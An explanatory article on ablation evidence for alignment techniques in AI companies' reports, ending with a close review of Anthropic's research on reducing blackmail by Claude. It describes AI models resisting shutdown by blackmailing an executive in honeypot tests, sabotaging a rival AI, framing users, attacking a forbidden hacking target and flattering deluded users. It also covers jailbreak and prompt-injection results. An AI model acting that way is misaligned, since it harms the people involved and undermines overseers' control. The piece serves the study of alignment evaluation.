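# How far to trust ablation claims about alignment techniques in AI companies' technical reports

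## What is an ablation claim about an alignment technique?

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or add one component of a system and compare the results. In machine learning, the component may be a dataset, a training step or a part of the model's design. AI companies run ablations on their alignment techniques, the training methods and datasets meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and sometimes publish the results. An ablation claim is a causal claim about what the component did. For example, the claim that training on certain documents made a model less likely to deceive users implies that the same model trained without them would have deceived users more often.

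The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed the term "ablation" from biology in the 1970s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes ablation as removing a system's components one by one and evaluating the modified system each time, as far as the system still works without them. Alignment techniques meet that condition fairly well, because a model that hasn't had safety training can still write, reason and use tools. Removing most of a language model's training would leave nothing to test.

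### The stages of training and the documents about them

Companies build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it only learns to behave like an assistant in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. Some companies also use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining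 text, such as invented articles about an AI system that behaves honestly.

Developers can apply an alignment technique at any of these points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions alignment improvements ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading of outputs in RL.

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards usually cover testing in much more detail than training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, but its section on the training process covers post-training in one sentence. A reader who finds a one-line ablation claim in a system card may have to look for the experiment behind it in a research paper or blog post about the technique, which has more room to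 describe it.

### The definition

Let C be the component under test and R the rest of the training recipe: the starting model, the other data, the order of the stages, the settings. Let Y be the outcome that the researchers measure, for example the share of test scenarios in which the model misbehaves. The effect of C is then a difference between two averages:

effect of C, given R = E[Y | R without C] − E[Y | R with C]

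E is the average over test scenarios and repeated training runs, since two runs of the same recipe do not produce identical models. A positive effect means C lowered misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour rate is 12% without C and 7% with it, the effect is 5 percentage points.

A one-sentence report usually leaves out most of what the formula contains. The effect holds for a particular recipe R and a particular measure Y, and either may differ from what the reader imagines. "Without C" also needs specifying. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablations, notes that an ablation may change a part of a method instead of removing it. Suppose a company takes 50,000 safety dialogues out of its training data. It can train on the smaller dataset or replace them with 50,000 ordinary dialogues. Each option gives a different baseline (the version without the component under test),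 and the measured effect may differ between them.

### Three comparisons that reports run together

Researchers can remove one component from the full recipe. This suits a company that already uses the recipe and wants to know whether it could drop a costly step. They can also add one component to a bare recipe that has little or no other alignment training. That result shows whether the technique does anything by itself, and is more useful to another developer who has no such training yet.

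Comparing a new release with the last one differs from an ablation because a company changes many things between releases. OpenAI makes this kind of comparison when it describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but it doesn't show how much each change between them contributed to the difference.

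OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses a high proportion of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and says it believes this reflects Astra's robustness training. That is plausible, particularly as half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. But Astra also differs from the older models in its pretraining and general ability, and separating these causes would require comparing Astra with a version that lacked the robustness training.

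The result of a release comparison also depends on which earlier model is used. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit. A technique new to Mythos 5.1 might have helped a good deal even though the model scored worse than Opus 5, or it might have done nothing, with other changes producing the improvement over Mythos 5.

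Companies sometimes have a suitable pair of models. Anthropic engages external evaluators to test versions of a model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Comparing the two comes much closer to an ablation, but the result applies to harmlessness training as a whole, not to any single technique within it.

### An example with two components

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between adding and removing a component. Suppose a company has two alignment techniques. Component A is a set of documents explaining why an assistant should not deceive people, and component B is a set of example conversations in which an assistant is honest. The company trains four versions of the model, with neither component, only A, only B, and both, and measures how often each version misbehaves.

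| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 30% | 5% |
| With A | 5% | 4% |

Adding A to the bare recipe lowers the misbehaviour rate by 25 points, from 30% to 5%. Removing A from the full recipe, which also includes B, raises the rate by only 1 point, from 4% to 5%. Both results are correct. They differ because A and B prevent mostly the same failures, so adding one when the other is already present prevents few additional failures.

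The separate effects therefore need not add up to the total. The full recipe gives a 26-point reduction, but the two "adding" results sum to 50 points and the two "removing" results sum to 2. A reader might think A indispensable after seeing only the 25-point result, or nearly worthless after seeing only the 1-point result. The second mistake could lead a company to drop both components because each seemed dispensable when removed alone, and so end up back at 30%.

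Adding a component can also change the rate less than removing it does. If A and B worked well only in combination, the rates might be 30% with neither, 29% with either alone and 4% with both. Adding A first would then lower the rate by 1 point, while removing it from the full recipe would raise the rate by 25 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives a single figure by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In the table above, A contributes 25 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 13. B's is also 13, and the two sum to the full 26. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes using the same idea to score individual neurons while allowing for interactions between them. For training recipes, the obstacle is the number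 of training runs. An exact calculation needs at least one run for every combination of components, which means at least 4 runs for two components and 1,024 for ten. The average is also of limited use because adding or removing A changes the score by either 25 points or 1 point, not by 13.

Real measurements can show the same pattern. OpenAI tested its models on computer and browser tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes by 10.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 18.8% to 8.0%, and by 0.4 points for GPT-6 Astra, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Part of the gap arises because Astra's rate could fall by at most 3.4 points, but the proportional reduction was also smaller, at 12% compared with 57% for Sol. Testing the confirmation policy requires no retraining because the model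 receives it as text in use, whereas testing a technique built into training does require retraining.

### Ablation inside a trained network

"Ablation" has a second meaning in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. There, it means switching off one part of a trained network. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the usual method as setting the output of a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer to zero while the network processes an input, and measuring how much performance drops. Researchers may instead substitute the part's average output. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), such an experiment should leave the rest of the model unchanged.

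A training technique can't be ablated this way, because safety data affects the whole network and there is no single part to switch off. The company has to train the model again without the data. This is far more expensive, which is one reason outsiders can seldom do it. In both kinds of ablation, though, what remains can make up for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that whatever was removed was doing little. From here on, "ablation" means the comparison of training recipes.

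### What an outsider would need to repeat one

To repeat a company's ablation, an outside team would need all the post-training data, including the component under test; the starting model, saved just before the technique is applied; the training code and its settings; enough computing power to train at least two models; and the tests, including the prompts and whatever program or model grades the answers. The training settings are easy to underrate. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite several studies in which reported gains came from changes to such settings rather than from the idea the researchers credited.

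Access to the released model provides very little of this, because that model includes the technique and is therefore only one side of the comparison. The company normally doesn't release the version without the technique, if it trained one at all.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Only IBM had released code that would let others train its model. Five companies had released their model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Eight disclosed nothing about the size or composition of their training data and gave neither access to it nor instructions for recreating it. The index's mitigations category includes alignment techniques. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any evaluation of how well their mitigations worked,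 and no company supplied the code and prompts to reproduce one.

Documents from 2026 suggest little change at the largest developers. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the quantity of data in broad bands, the highest with no upper limit, and describes the sources by general type. OpenAI says in the summary that it may use AI models to generate training examples for safety, but it does not itemise them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter item from June 2026, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

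Computing power is another barrier, and disclosure alone would not remove it. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model, which is small by current standards, cost about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and the experiments around it. A well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat some of that work. The leading companies publish no comparable figures for their much larger models.

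The companies give reasons for keeping these things private. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Wan and colleagues record the same explanation from Anthropic, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google's explanations are more specific. It says that details of its training data would help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power and architecture would expose trade secrets and assist reverse engineering. These are serious reasons not to publish a dataset or a training program, but much weaker reasons not to say what the baseline was or how many times the company trained each version.

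Bell and Kampman distinguish between repeating a result with methods as close as possible to the original and testing its conclusion by independent means. Outsiders can attempt only the independent test for most company ablations, by trying a similar technique on a model they can train. Success would be evidence that the technique works beyond the company that reported it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the outsiders would have measured the effect of C with a different R, and the company's figure could still be right for its own model.

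## What do company reports say about their alignment ablations?

Outsiders can seldom repeat a company's ablation, so they depend on what the company writes about it, which may be very little. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages, describes the safety effect of the model's final training stage in one sentence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) claims in one sentence that training improved resistance to attacks, and refers to a table. OpenAI gives more figures in its card for GPT-6 Astra and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

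The table below lists eight statements from these four documents in which the company links a training method to a safety-related behaviour. They are examples and can't be used to estimate how common each omission is. None are from Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese laboratory. "Not given" means the text around the statement lacks the information, though the company may well have it.

| Model | Component | Baseline | Test | Result | Training runs and uncertainty | Failed variants |
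|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Robustness training | Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Refusals of cybersecurity prompts rose from 59% to 91.5% | Runs not given; 95% confidence intervals | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Training against an automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% | Not given | Not given |
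| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking tasks with a forbidden target nearby | Attacks on the target fell from 55.4% to 0% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | Training to undo the model's own changes | GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | Long coding sessions | Score for preserving users' work was 0.53, against 0.18 and 0.08 | Not given | Not given |
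| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Safety training | Not given | Jailbreak prompts | "Greatly improve"; final violation rates of 0% to 2% | Not given | Not given |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Improved anti-sycophancy training | Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 | Conversations with deluded users | Delusions validated in 2% of cases, against 4% and 8% | Not given | Not given |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | Final RL stage | Not given | Not given | "Further improves safety"; no figure | Not given | Mentioned for reasoning ability only |
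| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | Fine-tuning data with 2% of tokens for helpfulness and safety | Not given | Benchmarks and human ratings | No harm to safety; no figure | Not given | Company tried other mixtures; no results |

None of these passages gives results for the same model trained without the component, so none of them, even those that use causal language, reports an ablation in the strict sense.

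### Comparisons with an earlier release

Five of the eight statements rely on a comparison with an earlier release. These comparisons vary a good deal in how much information they give about the training method.

The result for preserving users' work is one of the more persuasive. OpenAI had found that coding agents, when asked to clean up or reverse their changes, could also delete the user's work. It used simulated user work to train its agents to reverse only their own changes. On a test of this behaviour, the two earlier models differ by 0.10, while GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 0.35 above the better of them. Ordinary variation between releases is unlikely to explain so large a gap on the behaviour that OpenAI trained. The improvement looks narrow, however, since GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.86 on a more general test of avoiding destructive actions and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88.

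The jailbreak result for Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without describing them. OpenAI built the prompt set by instructing attacker models to jailbreak past GPT models, and it warns that lower scores for the earlier models are therefore expected. Prompts developed against an old model tend to work less well on any new one, even if the new model has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. This may explain part of the rise from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that adapt to their answers over several turns. Astra still did better than earlier models, and OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. This is better evidence that Astra is more robust, though it doesn't identify the cause.

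Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads. The figures in the table imply that the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop. Gray Swan, an outside company, also found an improvement, estimating that 15 attempts would produce at least one successful attack in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole difference.

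OpenAI was more open about the limits of its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It drew both tests from the same data as the training examples, and says they therefore don't show whether the model can resist new attacks. Compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking, resistance to attacks through connectors, such as a link to an email account, rose from 0.979 to 0.998, but resistance to attacks through function calls fell from 0.996 to 0.978.

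A company can also add such information after publication. Six days after releasing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how the hacking test related to training. OpenAI had not built training environments to target that test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This explanation took only a few sentences and is important for interpreting the result.

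### The comparison behind xAI's "greatly improve"

xAI describes its safety training in more detail than its evidence that the training worked. It fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on examples that reason about the company's refusal policy, then used RL on both harmless and harmful requests. It also used the model to produce attacks for training. After testing the result, xAI writes that safety training can "greatly improve" the system's robustness to attack.

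The sentence refers to a table with two columns, one for Grok 4.20 working as a single agent and one for several copies working together. There is no column for Grok 4.20 without safety training, or for any earlier Grok model. The single-agent version gave a forbidden answer to 0% of plain harmful requests and to 1% of those where the user added a jailbreak. The gap between those two figures measures how much the jailbreaks helped an attacker. Both figures come from the model after training, so they can't be used to work out how much the training helped. The table would be the same whether safety training had cut the rate with jailbreaks from 60% to 1% or from 3% to 1%.

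The table also contains much weaker results for agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on the AgentDojo test suite, and Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in another suite, AgentHarm. These rates might still be large improvements, but readers have no baseline to compare them with.

The training plausibly helped, because a model with no training in refusal will answer many harmful requests. xAI says it ran safety tests throughout training, so it may have the missing figures. The published evidence shows that the finished model resists one set of jailbreaks well, but gives no support for the claim that the training helped "greatly".

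For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, xAI does provide earlier models for comparison. It links the drop in how often the model validates users' delusions to improvements in anti-sycophancy training. In another test, which measures whether answers change when users express opposite beliefs, the rate was 36% for Grok 4, and 35% and 38% for the two configurations of Grok 4.20. If the training explains the drop in validated delusions, it is odd that it had no visible effect on this test. A third test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer, did show an improvement, from 7% to 4% for the single-agent version.

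xAI is more careful about honesty. On a test that pressures models to lie, the rate of lying fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, and xAI says this was "possibly due to improved instruction-following". The hedge suits the evidence. xAI also blames better instruction-following for a worse result: when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

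### Comparisons that need no retraining

Companies do publish comparisons with and without a safeguard when they can switch it on and off. OpenAI did this for its confirmation policy. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it introduced extra protections aimed mainly at biological weapons. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% (±0.30 points) of clearly harmful requests without the protections and 98.76% (±0.27 points) with them. Anthropic also reports that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

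Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which haven't had harmlessness training. When it developed Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several such snapshots for dangerous capabilities, alongside several that had gone through broad safety training. It wanted to avoid underestimating the model, so it counted every score that any snapshot achieved, and the difference between the two kinds of snapshot didn't matter for that purpose. Comparing how often the two kinds misbehave would require extra testing but no extra training.

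Anthropic has published some ablations in separate research posts. One of them, *Teaching Claude Why*, describes how the company reduced blackmail by Claude in test scenarios.

### Capability and safety in Microsoft's report

Microsoft AI lists scientific rigour among its design principles and writes that "every decision must be testable", with ablations as one way to test them. It shows in detail how this works for pretraining decisions.

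Microsoft AI tests a proposed change by training models of several sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder. It does this because the benefits of a new design or dataset often shrink as the computing budget grows. It first fits a curve to the baseline models:

L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error in predicting a set of test documents, and C is the cost of training. A sets the overall size of the error that training can remove, α sets how fast the error falls as cost rises, and E is the error that would remain however much the company spent. If a model with the proposed change reaches error L′ at cost C′, its efficiency gain is:

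EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

The numerator is what the baseline would have to cost to perform as well as the new design, so an efficiency gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more spending.

One of the report's examples concerns "experts", parts of a network, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Microsoft AI compared its chosen design, which has experts in every second layer, with one that has them in every layer, including one expert that processes everything. The alternative had an efficiency gain of 1.03 measured by arithmetic operations but only 0.82 measured by training time, so the company kept its own design. The comparison used models with 365 million to 2.6 billion parameters active at a time, against about 35 billion in the final model. Readers can see the baseline, the measure, the size of the effect and a rejected alternative that looked slightly better on one count,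 but even here the table of results has no margins of error.

Microsoft AI chooses between pretraining options using an overall score that gives half its weight to coding and the rest to science and engineering, mathematics, general knowledge and languages other than English. The score gives no weight to safety, which is understandable because the model has not yet learned to behave as an assistant at this stage.

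Microsoft AI brought safety in later, when it trained three specialist models, one of them for helpfulness and safety. It used SFT to combine what they had learned in a single model, then ran a final stage of RL. It says this last stage "further improves safety, over-refusals, and style", but gives no figures with that statement. The company also says that science and coding made up most of the text in the SFT stage without harming safety, and again gives no figures at that point.

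Microsoft AI's report gives evidence for one choice in safety training. The company gives any response that breaks its safety policy the lowest possible reward, however well written, instead of averaging the response's safety and quality scores. It chose this rule because 87.8% of the policy-breaking responses in a set it checked still scored 3 or higher from the model that rates quality. This is a good reason to expect the rule to help, but measuring whether it did, and by how much, would require comparing models trained with and without it.

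These passages describe post-training in less detail than pretraining, whether the outcome is capability or safety. Microsoft AI, for example, found that it had to keep some science and coding data in the final RL stage because the model's reasoning otherwise got slowly worse, but it gives no figures beside that statement.

Some of this is probably because measurement is difficult. During pretraining, Microsoft AI scores how well a model predicts fixed text. It prefers this to tests in which the model writes an answer, which cost more, may need another model as judge and can be thrown off by small differences in formatting. Most safety tests have these drawbacks, and running them on a whole ladder of models would be expensive. But measuring the effect of the final RL stage didn't require a ladder. The model from just before that stage already existed, and scoring the models from before and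 after it on a single safety test would have shown readers roughly how large the effect was.

Microsoft AI compares its finished model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public safety tests. Both models scored 88 on one of them, AIR-Bench. The company averaged its own model's scores over four runs of the test, but all four used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the score would vary if Microsoft AI trained the model again.

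### Stein-Perlman's criticism and the replies

Critics were pointing out a gap between companies' evidence and their conclusions before most of these reports were published. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) criticised how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do on safety.

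His main objection was that the companies didn't explain why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth. OpenAI still concluded that o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities, without explaining why or what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

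He also argued that the companies often failed to get the best performance out of their models, which made the models look less dangerous than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when the evaluation group METR tested it. Google DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

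All of this concerned capability tests, and only some of it carries over to alignment ablations. The point about missing explanations carries over, since a company that credits a training method with an improvement should also say what it compared and what result would have counted against the method. The point about weak testing applies differently, because a capability test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer, whereas an ablation test that seldom provokes misbehaviour finds low rates of it in both versions of the model. That may hide a real benefit as easily as exaggerate one.

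The comments under the post included no identifiable reply from any of the companies. One commenter agreed that cyber tests understated what models could do, and said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown security flaws. Another agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning but defended its high thresholds, arguing that a model can do very well on the tests and still be of limited use in practice because the tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning. A third asked who decides what counts as a good test.

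In one exchange about alignment, a commenter complained that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had only a few lines about the model blackmailing people in tests. Stein-Perlman replied that it wasn't obvious what further details would help, and that 30 pages of the card were about alignment. He said he had written about capabilities because companies said they based their safety decisions on those results, and Anthropic did not base its decisions on the alignment tests.

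Later reviews have also looked at capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, compared recent reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, and recommended more transparency where reporting was limited. Criticism of alignment evidence has been less systematic. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a September 2026 commentary, argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the evidence for Astra's alignment seem unjustified.

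Stein-Perlman's reason for setting alignment aside has weakened since he wrote. In November 2025, Anthropic said it no longer expected its tests of whether a model could automate AI research to determine which safeguards were necessary. For models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, it would instead write reports on the risk of sabotage, in which it has to argue that the model is aligned or monitored well enough. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling alignment its primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour and had introduced alignment tests that could block a model's internal use.

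## What does Anthropic's account of reducing blackmail by Claude establish?

Anthropic's research on blackmail by Claude is much closer to a true ablation than the eight statements in the table above. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model on different data, tested each for misbehaviour, and gave figures for both sides of their main comparisons. They also removed individual steps from the process that produced their best dataset. Their technical post is on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, and a shorter public post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, covers the same work.

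### The tests

The blackmail scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of AI models in simulated companies. In the main version, as described by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the model finds evidence of an executive's affair and documents showing that the company will soon replace it with a model less in line with its values. It can then threaten to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown. In some trials, the model's instructions also gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. Some earlier Claude models blackmailed the executive, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic.

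A honeypot evaluation is a staged scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. Often another AI model reads the transcript and judges whether the first model took the opportunity, so the measured rate of misbehavior depends on the judge's instructions. The instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that uses the blackmail test, count a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the target and implies that the affair will be leaked unless they comply. A model passes if it considers blackmail but decides against it, or if it only reports the affair to somebody else.

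The scenario is deliberately artificial. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer more options. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was supposed to produce something vivid to describe to policymakers. Such a test can still show whether one model misbehaves more than another, but its percentages don't estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

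Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). The results below for Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model from May 2025, are averages over blackmail, sabotage and framing. Anthropic pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail study, so the model could not have learned about the test from its pretraining data.

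### Examples of good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on situations very like the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They ran the model on these scenarios, used a judge model to discard the responses that took the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

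The team then added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, while the model generated the responses. The most successful instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The team removed the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 learned from the scenario and the response alone. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset from roughly 29 million tokens to 85 million cut it to about 1%.

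The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the content of the responses matters, because both datasets used the same kind of scenario and included only responses in which the model behaved well. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the drop, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

Anthropic concludes that a model learns more from examples of admirable reasoning than from examples of good behaviour alone. In the appendix's two sample transcripts, the assistant refuses to misbehave both times, but it thinks more about its ethical obligations in the one written under the extra instruction. This explanation is plausible, but the instruction also encouraged transparency, respect for rules and deference to humans, any of which could have helped. Longer responses could have helped too, since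 equal numbers of transcripts may contain different amounts of text. A more direct test would be to train one model on the best transcripts and another on the same transcripts with the explanations deleted and the actions kept.

The 3% figure is also the best result from several instructions, eight of which appear in the appendix. Picking the best of eight tends to make a result look slightly better than it is, but is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

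### Advice on ethical dilemmas

In the dataset that Kutasov and colleagues preferred, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the tests the assistant has to act. In one example, chosen at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs but says it shouldn't be the one to recommend a number.

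Training on 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the best result from the scenarios that resembled the tests. The team reports a 28-fold reduction in data, which is about 85 million tokens divided by 3 million, so the matched result must be the one of about 1%.

This is more impressive than the same score from training on scenarios that resemble the honeypots, because the model had to apply what it learned from advising a user to its own conduct. There is also some evidence from a broader test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI model probes another for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice did best on the test's overall measure of misalignment. Training on scenarios that resembled the honeypots had not reduced misalignment on this kind of measure.

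The honeypot tests were less independent of the advice data than the difference in format suggests. Kutasov and colleagues call the blackmail test "held out" because it wasn't in the training data. A stricter definition also excludes any test that researchers used to design or select the training. According to the appendix, the team generated the advice data starting from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also tried many datasets and compared them by their honeypot scores. This doesn't make the reduction unreal, but it makes the honeypot score a less reliable guide to how well the method would work on a problem nobody had in mind.

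### The six-step pipeline and its ablation

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice data in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
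5. Claude wrote a response, under an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on text it had written itself, so the improvement didn't come from copying a stronger model. Sonnet 4 could evidently produce better answers when given the constitution and a chance to revise, and training made it behave better without that help.

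The team then tested the pipeline by leaving steps out, training a model on each version of the data and measuring its misalignment rate. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, which was within the error bars of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, only three percentage points below Sonnet 4's starting rate of 22%.

The result for step 6 is one of the clearest findings in the post. An 18-point difference is hard to explain by chance in a test of any reasonable size, although the discussion doesn't give the number of scenarios or training runs behind each percentage. The result for step 4 shows less, because the full pipeline already gives about 1%, which leaves almost no room for any step to show a benefit on this test. Improving the prompts might still help with other behaviour, or in a less effective pipeline.

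Kutasov and colleagues write that the rewrite alone "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate". That is correct for removing step 6 from this pipeline, but it doesn't follow that rewriting would reduce misalignment 19-fold elsewhere. A step's effect can depend on the rest of the recipe, as step 5 shows. Extra instructions at the writing stage cut the rate from 15% to 3% for the scenarios that resembled the tests, but for the advice data, responses written under an extra instruction and not rewritten left the rate at 19%. The two experiments also differed in the wording of the instruction and the amount of data, so the reason for the contrast isn't clear.

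The ablation also doesn't show which part of the rewrite helped. The rewrite gave Claude both a second attempt at the response and a section of the constitution to work from. Having Claude revise its answers without seeing the constitution would show how much the constitution contributed. This matters to other companies, which could easily add a round of revision but might not have a constitution.

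### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AI systems before it learns to act as an assistant. According to their explanation of the blackmail, Claude's safety training was almost entirely chat and included little about acting as an agent, so in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI might in fiction. They tested Sonnet 4 on a version of the sabotage scenario, varying the AI's name, and it misbehaved less when the name was Claude. This fits the explanation, since safety training had associated that name with good behaviour.

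If that explanation is right, better stories should help. The team took a pretrained model, trained it on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, and then gave it ordinary chat training. Its misalignment rate was significantly lower than that of a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests.

A larger dataset combined stories with documents about the constitution. To write the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split them into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude revised every draft, and the team filtered the results by how well they agreed with the constitution. Training on the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The appendix also describes a mixture of more than 300 million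 tokens; training on it cut the rate from over 60% to 25%.

These rates are not comparable with those from the earlier experiments, which began with a released model and averaged over three tests.

| Training data | Starting point | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples resembling the tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better responses | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | About 3% |
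| The same with 85 million tokens | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of difficult advice | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three honeypots | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | Pretrained model, then chat training | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The drop from 65% to 19% is the largest in percentage points, but 19% is still a high rate of blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate kept falling as they added documents, up to 350 million tokens, and they expect larger datasets to lower it further. The smaller datasets had a slightly different mix of documents, but the researchers don't expect this to have affected the trend much.

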